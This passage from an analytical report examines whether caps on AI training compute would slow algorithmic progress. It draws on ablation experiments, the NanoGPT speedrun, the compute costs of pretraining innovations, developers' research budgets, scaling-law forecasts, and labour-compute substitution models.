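| Layer normalisation (stabilises the numbers inside the network) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (moves data through the chip more efficiently) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compares each token with only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

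Sanderson and colleagues class the first three methods as compute-independent and the last two as compute-dependent. Their main result is a combined gain of about 3.5 in the smaller model, which they take as evidence that progress would continue if compute were frozen. But this gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If it kept shrinking as models grew, little of it would remain at the frontier, so "compute-independent" may be too strong a label.

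The other two methods went from harmful to nearly neutral, which fits the idea that some innovations need scale. But one of the numbers for sparse attention looks wrong. In the larger model, its loss was 3.42, well below the baseline's 3.54, so by the paper's definition its gain should have been above 1, but it is reported as 0.96.

The experiments also measure the value of methods that developers already use. Layer normalisation dates from 2016, and no frontier developer would get a 1.84-fold gain by adopting it now. The results show that methods of this type exist, but not how many remain to be found.

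Josephson (2025), a co-author, guesses in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent innovations account for about 99% of the cumulative historical gain, and calls the others "small peanuts" by comparison. Even so, a developer under a cap could combine several small gains. Josephson cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that frontier companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. Five 1.2-fold improvements would give a gain of about 2.5-fold if they multiplied fully, but the ablation experiments suggest they might not.

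### A model in which progress stops

How badly could a cap affect progress if new methods strongly favoured large runs? Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme case. If capability C simply tracked effective compute, so that C = A × T, then doubling A would always double C. (C no longer stands for compute here.) The alternative is

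C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Better methods raise capability only while A is below T. After that, the methods are too advanced for the available compute, and capability cannot rise above T × T.

The table shows both formulas with invented numbers. Compute stays at 10 throughout, while researchers double A every year.

| Year | A | T | Capability with C = A × T | Capability with C = min(A, T) × T |
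|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 16 | 10 | 160 | 100 |
| 4 | 32 | 10 | 320 | 100 |

For the first two years, the cap seems to have no effect on the value of new methods. In the third year, capability reaches its ceiling of 100, and further research adds nothing until T rises.

If T had instead doubled every year along with A, it would have reached 160 by year 4, and both formulas would give a capability of 32 × 160 = 5,120. So we cannot tell which formula is right from a long period of growing compute, as long as compute stays ahead of the methods. We can tell from experiments at several scales. In a run with T = 10, the methods of years 3 and 4 perform equally well, but in a run with T = 40, the newer ones perform twice as well.

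Cunningham and colleagues say that the MIT results conclusively rule out the simple formula A × T. That seems right for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, where the gain visibly changed with scale. But these results don't support the extreme formula either, because the modern transformer had a sizeable advantage even in tiny runs. The truth could lie anywhere between the two. Even if the extreme formula were correct, how soon progress reached the ceiling would depend on how far A was below T when the cap began. The example had room for a fivefold improvement, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for today's frontier models.

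The researchers also suggest why such a ceiling might never limit progress. Methods may favour large runs because everyone expected runs to grow. The researchers ask why we don't already know of designs that would produce superintelligence if we had enough compute to run them efficiently. One answer is that people have little reason to look for designs they can't use or test, so they look for methods that suit the runs they can carry out now or expect to carry out soon.

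On this view, a lasting limit on compute would lead researchers to shift their efforts toward getting the most out of runs of the permitted size, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. People often cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example, since it worked with restricted access to advanced chips.

The theory explains why past progress might be a poor guide to progress under a cap, but it doesn't show that many good methods for a fixed scale exist. It also depends on the cap lasting, because a developer who expected the cap to end within a year would have good reason to keep working on methods for larger runs.

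### Comparing this year's methods with last year's

Davidson's essay considers whether AI systems could rapidly improve their own software while compute stays constant, which raises the same problem as a cap on training compute. Davidson accepts that scale dependence inflates estimates of algorithmic progress, but argues that the effect on companies' own estimates is probably small.

The size of the bias depends on how much training runs grow between a method's discovery and the measurement of its benefit. If researchers discovered mixture of experts when the largest runs used 10²² FLOP but measured its benefit only once the largest runs used 10²⁵, most of the apparent algorithmic progress could come from the thousandfold increase in compute.

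Davidson guesses that companies instead compare their newest model with the previous year's methods. Training compute may have tripled in that time, which is far less than a thousandfold increase. In the first section's example of two models trained a year apart, the measured gain was about 3.3, and testing the new methods in a run the size of the old one reduced it only to 2.5. Davidson suspects that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from these comparisons. If so, the rumoured gains would need only a modest correction.

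All these numbers are made up, but they are not unusually favourable to Davidson's case. They imply that the gain grows as C^0.26, where C is compute. That exponent is about two thirds of the one that separates the transformer from the LSTM. Successive generations of transformers probably differ less than that. The exponent is only about 0.05 between the older and newer transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained. With compute tripling, an exponent of 0.05 would inflate a year's gain by about 5%, while an invention as scale-dependent as the transformer would inflate it by about 50%.

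A small error in the yearly rate still compounds over a long cap. Over five years, algorithmic efficiency would grow about 400-fold at 3.3-fold a year, but only about 100-fold at 2.5-fold a year. Davidson's argument applies to companies' internal measurements, which outsiders can't see, and not to published estimates that compare models a decade apart, like those of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Davidson calls on companies to publish the data needed to check the argument.

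Another limitation is that the comparison takes the new methods as given. If a company discovered some of its 2026 methods only because it could test them in larger runs, retesting them at the 2025 scale would not reveal this.

### Seven years of training GPT-2

A more direct way to study progress at a fixed scale is to measure how much easier it has become to train the same model. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, is useful for this because hobbyists and researchers have kept retraining it. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match it fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. At first sight, this suggests that progress at a small, constant scale has been nearly as fast as most estimates of progress across the whole field.

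The figure appears to come from an analysis by Parker Whitfill, which METR (2026) summarises in an April post. Whitfill estimated a 707-fold reduction in training time on fixed hardware. The estimate therefore excludes the benefit of faster chips, but it includes software that makes the same chip perform more operations per second, for example by using less precise numbers or moving data more efficiently. These improvements save time and money but don't reduce the number of operations, so they would not help a developer limited to a set number of FLOP.

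The saving in FLOP was much smaller, at 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year according to METR, or about 27- to 41-fold over seven years. Most of the remaining factor of about 20 must come from getting more operations per second out of the chips.

A similar figure does include better hardware. It comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and is reproduced in Willison (2026). OpenAI's original training run took a week on 32 of Google's chips and cost about $43,000. By January 2026, Karpathy could beat the original model's score on a set of 22 tests in about three hours for $73. The cost fell 600-fold, again about 2.5-fold a year, but partly because computation got cheaper. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach (2026) estimates that the price per operation fell about 11-fold between 2019 and 2024. Dividing by 11 leaves a reduction of roughly 55-fold, or 1.8-fold a year,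 and some of that still comes from higher speed rather than fewer operations.

Much of the detailed evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Participants publish their code, and anyone can build on the current record. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

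Gundlach used AI tools to estimate the FLOP behind each record and found that almost all the improvement came from using fewer operations. The contest's starting program already ran efficiently but still used a design close to that of 2019, so the gain is spread over the full seven years, which gives about 1.6-fold a year. The contest keeps the data fixed, and Gundlach roughly estimates that better data, and better use of it, would add another factor of ten, raising the rate to 2.2-fold a year. The data estimate is uncertain because it relies on a single test of sentence completion and because OpenAI published little about how it trained GPT-2.

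These rates would make a considerable difference under a cap. Over three years, methods become about four times as efficient if they improve 1.6-fold a year and about eleven times as efficient at 2.2-fold, compared with 27 times at threefold. Progress at a fixed small scale has therefore been slower than the headline estimates, but well above zero.

The speedrun is also some evidence about redirected research, since its rules force participants to work at one scale. METR sorted the records by the source of their ideas. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries accounted for a 6.7-fold gain, and adaptations of existing work accounted for a 3-fold gain. Ideas that participants invented themselves accounted for only a 1.6-fold gain in almost two years. The imported ideas came from a field whose compute was growing, and there might be fewer of them under a universal cap.

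But contributors did invent more as existing ideas ran down. Only one of the first 20 records relied on a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones. In a July study, METR (2026) found that the average improvement per record had stayed steady and that each 1% gain still took contributors around 16 hours of work, although the researchers had expected the effort to rise. They estimated the hours from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's ratings, so the figure is only approximate.

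It is less clear how many of these tricks would help a large model. The best example of one that did is Muon, an optimizer that a participant invented for the speedrun and that Chinese developers later used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Gundlach found that the contest's improvements worked about as well with 1.5 billion parameters as with 124 million, though the gains were slightly larger in the small model. But the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the innovations are unlikely to scale. Participants can save time with settings that suit one model size and would be useless at another.

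A contest at the size of a frontier training run would be a much better test of what a cap would do, but it would be extremely expensive. METR points out that testing whether a new pretraining method works in a frontier model may take millions of dollars of compute.

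## How much compute does it take to discover better algorithms?

People who expect caps to do little often accept that algorithmic research uses a great deal of compute, but they argue that researchers spread it over many small runs, which a limit on the largest runs would not affect. They also argue that researchers usually know from small runs how an idea will perform before they try it in a big one. If better algorithms have contributed about as much to past progress as bigger runs have, even a permanent ban on runs above today's size would at most roughly double the time needed to reach a given capability.

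Opponents reply that algorithmic progress itself depends on compute. Researchers have always had more ideas than they could test, and testing them takes compute. Neural networks with shortcut connections, which let signals skip layers, existed decades before anyone had the hardware to show how useful they were. On this view, algorithms would stop improving soon after compute stopped growing. But a cap on each training run lets total compute keep growing, so this argument applies to such a cap only if the experiments needed for progress have to be large.

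### What 36 innovations cost

Barnett tried to measure how large the experiments behind 36 pretraining innovations were. The innovations were used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, and include those the two models inherited from their predecessors. They range from network designs and optimizers to ways of splitting a training run across many chips. For each one, Barnett added up the training compute of every model in the original paper's experiments. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some methods need a lot of hardware for a short time.

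Developing the transformer took little compute. All the models in the original paper, including the ablations, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single Nvidia H100. The innovation in the catalogue that took the most compute is multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once. Its experiments took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, almost 10,000 times as much as the transformer's.

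Testing a method called ZeRO, by contrast, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s but almost no FLOP. ZeRO saves memory by dividing the data that training keeps in memory among many chips, so that no chip has to store all of it. It gives mathematically the same result as ordinary training, so the tests only had to measure speed and memory use, which takes a few training steps instead of a whole run. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of FLOP, most of them for this reason.

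About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a limit of eight H100s. This is why Barnett doubts that caps alone would slow algorithmic progress much. The next table applies several limits to the catalogue's figures, treating each as a limit on all the experiments behind one innovation combined.

| Limit (FLOP) | Innovations possible, out of 36 | Innovations from 2024 possible, out of 8 |
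|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 14 | 0 |
| 10²¹ | 18 | 0 |
| 10²² | 24 | 1 |
| 10²³ | 29 | 3 |
| 10²⁴ | 36 | 8 |

Most of the innovations that the strictest caps would have allowed are old. A cap at GPT-2's level would have blocked half of the innovations overall, but all eight from 2024. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have blocked none of the innovations, and it is a hundred times lower than the 10²⁶ FLOP cap in this report's earlier examples. A cap on individual runs would have been even less restrictive, because most of the compute totals in the table cover several runs.

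The requirements are rising, however. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of compute, the FLOP used per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold. Chips only became about 1.3 times as cost-effective each year, so researchers must also have been using more expensive hardware or using it for longer. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts that caps at those levels might slow progress, though they would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

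If the trend continued, the median would reach 10²⁶ FLOP around 2033. A fixed cap on research compute could therefore become more restrictive every year. But this assumes that the trend reflects how much compute research needs. Barnett found that researchers with more hardware also used more FLOP, which is what we would expect if people simply run the largest experiments their hardware allows.

### Costs missing from the count

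Several of the study's omissions make caps look less effective than they are. Barnett counted only experiments reported in published papers about successful ideas. If researchers try ten ideas for every one that works, and each uses about the same amount of compute, then a success takes ten times the published figure. The count also leaves out the earlier research that each idea built on.

It also misses much of the work needed to confirm that an idea still helps in larger models. In one example from the catalogue, OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP in its original paper on fill-in-the-middle, a method that teaches a model to complete text with a gap in it. DeepSeek later used even more, 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, on experiments to validate the method.

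Validating an idea would be a problem mainly under a limit on total research compute. Under a per-run cap, a developer could still test the idea at the largest model size it was allowed to release, and would have no immediate need to know how the idea performed in a bigger model.

Other omissions make caps look stronger than they are. The researchers in the catalogue had no reason to use as little compute as possible. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier, or use fewer chips for longer if the limit applied to hardware. They would probably also favour ideas that take less compute to test. Modest savings would not bring many more innovations under a cap, because the compute used varies so widely between innovations. Halving the compute used for each one, for example, would bring only three more under a limit of 10²¹ FLOP. A tenfold reduction would make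 a bigger difference.

Barnett also gives every innovation equal weight, which could bias the result either way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gain up to 2023 to the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling law. A cap at GPT-2's level would easily have permitted the transformer but would have blocked the discovery of the scaling law, which took experiments totaling about 10²³ FLOP, unless the researchers had found a way to reach the same conclusion with less compute.

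OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind often work at the largest scales and keep many of their methods secret, so the catalogue could be missing the innovations that took the most compute to discover. It is hard to say how including them would change the findings.

The study also excludes post-training. Barnett suggested that post-training innovations might take less compute to develop, because post-training used much less compute than pretraining, but warned that this could change. There are signs that it has. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the chip time behind Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). More than 90% of that went to development instead of final runs, so experiments with reinforcement learning used more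 chip time than the final pretraining run of the largest model, which took 1.05 million GPU-hours.

### Where research compute goes

Developers' budgets suggest a very different answer from Barnett's catalogue. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of released models.

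The $5 billion comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors. These listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. It priced the final run of GPT-4.5 by estimating that OpenAI had rented 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. For other models, it estimated the FLOP and converted them into dollars. The total is uncertain, partly because the documents date from September 2024 and include a projection for the end of the year.

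Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these disclosures with estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train. Final training runs were again a small part of the total. The estimate for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million.

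For two smaller projects, researchers had access to the developers' own records. Morrison and colleagues found that final runs took 17.8% of the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3, not counting synthetic data generation. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) found that final runs took less than 4% for Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai.

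| Developer | Period or model | Final runs as a share of research and training compute | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 9.6% | Dollars |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% | Dollars |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% | Dollars |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 | 17.8% | GPU-hours |
| Kyutai | Moshi | Under 4% | GPU-hours |

At the companies, the remainder includes synthetic data and models that were never released, as well as experiments. Denain and Wu add that measuring in dollars overstates the number of operations that go into research, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a carefully planned final run. Even so, five developers of very different sizes all used most of their research and training compute on something other than the models they released.

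Kyutai's logs give the sizes of individual experiments, which these totals don't. They record 3,534 training runs, excluding the development of the text model on which Moshi builds. About 42% of the runs used less than one GPU-day each (one chip for one day) and together accounted for a negligible amount of compute. The largest 13% used 89% of the compute, including 30% used by 19 runs of more than three GPU-years each.

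Kyutai carried out many small runs, as opponents of caps assume, but most of its compute went into a few big ones, some as big as the main model's final pretraining run. Based on the shares López-Rauhut and colleagues report, that final run took about five GPU-years, and runs of more than five GPU-years accounted for 43% of the compute in that phase.

A frontier cap would still have had no effect on Kyutai. If its H100s ran at 40% of their top speed, five GPU-years would come to about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP limit. A small laboratory can also repeat its full-sized run, which a frontier developer might not be able to do. Cunningham and colleagues note that it is unclear how the big companies divide their experiment compute, so outsiders cannot tell how much of OpenAI's research happens in runs close to the size of its largest models.

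Moshi also shows that new designs take more experimentation than familiar ones. Total compute was about 6.5 times that of the final run for its fairly standard text model, and about 40 times for its main speech model, which had few precedents. Developers who had to rely on new algorithms under a cap might also see this ratio rise.

### Spending a lot does not mean needing it

A company might spend billions on experiments because progress would stop without them, or because they speed it up enough to be worth the money. Cunningham and colleagues explain how economists would interpret the spending. A company that minimises its costs divides its budget so that an extra dollar buys the same amount of progress wherever it is spent. Each input's share of the budget then equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when the company has 1% more of that input.

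Suppose experiment compute takes 60% of a research budget and salaries take the rest. (The real split is unknown, and the 90% figure for OpenAI leaves out salaries.) A 1% cut in experiment compute would then reduce research effort by about 0.6%. If the same elasticity held for larger cuts, halving the compute would leave 0.5^0.6, or about 66%, of the effort. However, budget shares give the elasticity only for small changes, and the damage from a large cut depends on how well researchers' labour can replace compute.

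Some of the compute also has little to do with discovering algorithms. At Kyutai, debugging and failed runs took almost 14% of the compute, and ablations and safety analyses for the published paper took another 11%. Morrison and colleagues report that development took about half of the compute for earlier Olmo models but 82% for Olmo 3, because the newer models go through more stages of training and each stage has its own settings to tune. Tuning these settings for one model may teach researchers little about the next.

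Research compute is now also used to run AI assistants. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That figure includes the cost of serving customers, but it suggests that the 2024 estimate describes a much smaller operation than today's.

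The spending wasn't necessarily wasted, though. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. If ideas get harder to find, the equation in the first section implies that progress needed that growth in inputs. This is hard to test against history, because the leading developers' experiment compute has never stayed flat for long.

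### Predicting large runs from small ones

The many-small-runs argument depends on small experiments being informative. To make them informative, developers build a scaling ladder, a series of models that follow the same recipe but use more and more compute. They measure the loss of each one, fit a curve and extend it to the size they care about. To compare two designs, they can build a ladder for each and see which curve is lower at that size.

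Marin, an open research project, publicly registered a forecast before its largest training run to test whether smaller runs can predict the results of larger ones. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, a series of smaller runs predicted the final loss of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP to within 0.2%, using 1/300 of that model's training compute.

A test on a much larger model, Microsoft's 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2, appeared in November. Microsoft first trained five smaller models, which use an estimated 0.7 to 7 billion parameters for each token. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits a curve to their results and extrapolates it to about 130 times as much compute. The curve predicted the large model's final loss to within 0.3%. The fit also used three measurements from the first 23% of the large model's training, so the prediction didn't rely on the small models alone.

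An error of 0.3% sounds tiny, but so are the effects that researchers are looking for. Microsoft's own fit for models at the end of training is

L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C / 10²²)^(−0.177)

where L is the loss and C is training compute. At 10²⁵ FLOP, this gives a loss of about 0.822. An error of 0.3% is then equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 11%. An innovation with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2, which Amodei described as a regular occurrence at frontier companies, would lower the loss by only about 0.5%. The forecast is therefore accurate enough to plan a training run, but the error is more than half the size of the improvement a researcher might want to detect. Comparing two ladders should work better than this suggests if both forecasts are wrong in the same direction, as they might be for similar designs trained on the same data.

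Researchers are also improving the method. *ArchSpace* (2026), a system for comparing network designs, adjusts its forecasts for the learning rate and batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each update). Its predictions for larger runs were within 0.5% for both designs it tested. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also accounts for batch size, and outperforms the standard Chinchilla formula when extrapolating up to 1,000-fold.

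If a ladder can reliably predict a run 100 to 300 times larger, a developer working under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP could do much of its testing with 3 × 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP at a time. That much compute is within reach of many companies and is around the level Barnett projects for the median innovation in 2028.

### When small experiments mislead

Many researchers distrust small experiments because promising results often disappear at scale. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that poor tuning is often the cause. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many combinations of settings, such as learning rates, and fitted scaling laws to the best results. With only 4 combinations at each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

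Small models need this much tuning because few settings suit them. About 8% of random combinations of settings came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a handful of settings in a small model may therefore reject a good idea, or conclude that only large experiments can be trusted. Thorough tuning is feasible at this size, since 65,536 runs with 4 million parameters use about as much compute as one run with a billion. If Lourie and colleagues are right, developers could replace some of their large experiments with carefully tuned small ones.

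Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on an old question, whether the layers that stabilise a transformer's internal numbers should go before or after its main operations. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on "before". Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer with about 1,500 small runs, which together used about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. But they already knew the answer, and their data did not clearly favour it. When they let each design's curve level off at its own minimum loss, the curves predicted that "after" would do better at sizes larger than any they had tested. They chose "before" partly because it was easier to tune and partly because it did better when they assumed the same minimum for both.

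Having to estimate that minimum is a general weakness of extrapolation. The minimum has little effect on the results of small models, which are still far above it, but it largely determines the forecast for very large ones. When Lourie and colleagues repeated their fits with different samples of 128 runs at each size, the estimated minimum varied widely. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it.

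Improvements in data are even harder to test with little compute. When two models train on the same data, the one with the lower loss is generally more capable, so researchers can compare designs by loss alone. That comparison is no longer reliable when the data differs. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover research on data, which may account for much of recent progress. One data innovation in Barnett's catalogue, finishing pretraining on high-quality text, took 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP to develop.

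Researchers could instead measure abilities directly, but benchmark scores are less predictable than loss. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) identifies one cause in multiple-choice tests. A model's score depends on the probability it assigns to the right answer relative to a few specific wrong ones. To predict the score, researchers must also forecast how the probabilities of those wrong answers change with scale.

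Reinforcement learning may be where small experiments help least. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that its theory is less developed than that of pretraining, so the team had to run several experiments on each base model to find good settings. This research uses up compute quickly because every test involves the full-sized model. Meta suggests that the problem is becoming more manageable, claiming that reinforcement learning for its Muse Spark model now brings "smooth, predictable gains" (Fortune, 2026). Smooth gains within one model would make longer runs easier to plan, but they wouldn't show that a new training method that works in a small model will also work in a large one.

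## Can researchers or AI agents make up for scarce compute?

A developer with too little compute for experiments can use more labour to get more out of each one. Its researchers can spend longer choosing which ideas to test, stop unpromising runs early and work harder at extrapolating from small models. Companies once had to hire people to do this work, but they can now also use AI agents. If labour replaces compute easily, a cap that makes experiments scarce would slow research only a little, and AI agents could speed it up a great deal. If it replaces compute poorly, developers would have more ideas than they could test.

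### Ten times the labour, the same compute

In the first section's equation for the production of ideas, the only input was experiment compute, X. To include labour, economists replace X with research effort, R, which combines both inputs:

R = [½X^r + ½H^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

H is research labour, human or AI, and the halves give the two inputs equal weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes. When it is below 1, they are complements, and more of one is of little use without more of the other. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes R = √(XH).)

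Suppose a company starts with one unit of each input and then adds labour while its compute stays at one unit. The table shows the resulting research effort.

| Labour | σ = 2 (easy substitution) | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 (poor substitution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

With ten times the labour, the company gets more than four times the research effort if labour substitutes easily for compute, but less than twice as much if it substitutes poorly. In the second case, even infinitely many researchers would only double the effort, because they would be waiting for chips to test their ideas.

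The columns barely differ when labour only doubles, so the value of σ mattered less when companies could add labour only by hiring. It is also hard to work out from their past behaviour.

### Opposite answers from one dataset

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the way AI companies responded to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that minimises its costs chooses its inputs so that

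X/H = (w/p)^σ

where w is the price of labour and p the price of compute. (This is the version with equal weights.) If σ is large, companies should respond to cheaper compute by using far more of it per employee. If σ is close to zero, they should hardly change the ratio.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The regressions use only 27 observations. In the first version of the analysis, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) was 2.58, so a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6% more compute per employee. On this estimate, labour and compute are good substitutes.

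The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest frontier model, and that raw compute matters only because it pays for them. The number of such experiments is

N = x × (research compute) / (training compute)

The factor x accounts for extrapolation from smaller runs, so it is 1,000 if researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the frontier size. Compute got cheaper, but models grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

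Both versions have problems. If the first were right, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but doing so reversed the conclusion. The first estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. One alternative gives 0.89, which would make labour and compute weak complements.

The second version relies on the worst data. The companies had not published their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. As a result, N is constant in their data, although the second version is meant to measure how companies trade N off against labour. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. They also pieced together many of the wage figures from job advertisements and salary websites.

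Even if the second version is right, a per-run cap would ease the scarcity of near-frontier experiments, which this version attributes to the continued growth of frontier models. The cap would stop that growth, so a company that doubled its research compute could run twice as many experiments at the permitted size. A cap on all research compute would not ease the scarcity.

### Forecasts if compute growth slows

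*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* leaves labour out of its forecast, so it does not have to address how well labour can substitute for compute. It forecasts METR's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take skilled people an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

In the forecasting model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only through experiment compute. If experiment compute grows steadily, the growth of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of it, λ/β, where λ and β are the exponents from the first section. This gives

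g_horizon = c × (g_T + (λ/β) × g_X)

Each g is a growth rate, T is training compute, X is experiment compute and c is a constant. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

The researchers combined this with OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029. With the slowdown, it would reach that success rate in 2033, and it would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown begins.

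These delays could be too short, because the model assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. The researchers tested this assumption on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found weak signs of diminishing returns. When they accounted for this, the estimated delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

The dates are probably outdated, because the trend has steepened. According to METR figures cited by Tadepalli, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The relationship between compute and progress is more useful here, since it also applies to a cap. The researchers cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If training and experiment compute had been growing equally fast, a per-run cap that stopped only the growth of training compute would roughly halve the growth of the time horizon.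 If a cap stopped the growth of both, the growth of the time horizon would gradually fall towards zero.

All this assumes that compute is the only thing holding research back. The researchers state that their model therefore rules out self-sustaining software progress, in which AI keeps improving its own software without more compute. They also sketch a variant with human labour, in which σ is 1 and labour has about twice the weight of experiment compute. Halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Labour makes little difference here partly because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, but a workforce of AI agents could grow much faster.

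### When would progress accelerate on fixed compute?

Better algorithms produce more capable models, which can then help find still better algorithms. Working against this loop, each further improvement is harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if the loop is strong enough to speed it up with no growth in compute or human labour. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

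- the return to research, or how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the number of ECI points gained when effective compute rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7

They set the first number to 1 by assuming that efficiency and effort both grow threefold a year. The third is about 6.5, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, which means one more ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the company would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

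To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers in an Anthropic survey said AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. On these figures, AI was speeding up research, but not yet enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

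The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. It relies on engineers' own impressions from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be 2% to 4% per point. An engineer who works four times as fast also doesn't make research as a whole four times as fast, since experiments still take time and chips. But the gain per point has probably been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the latest models add.

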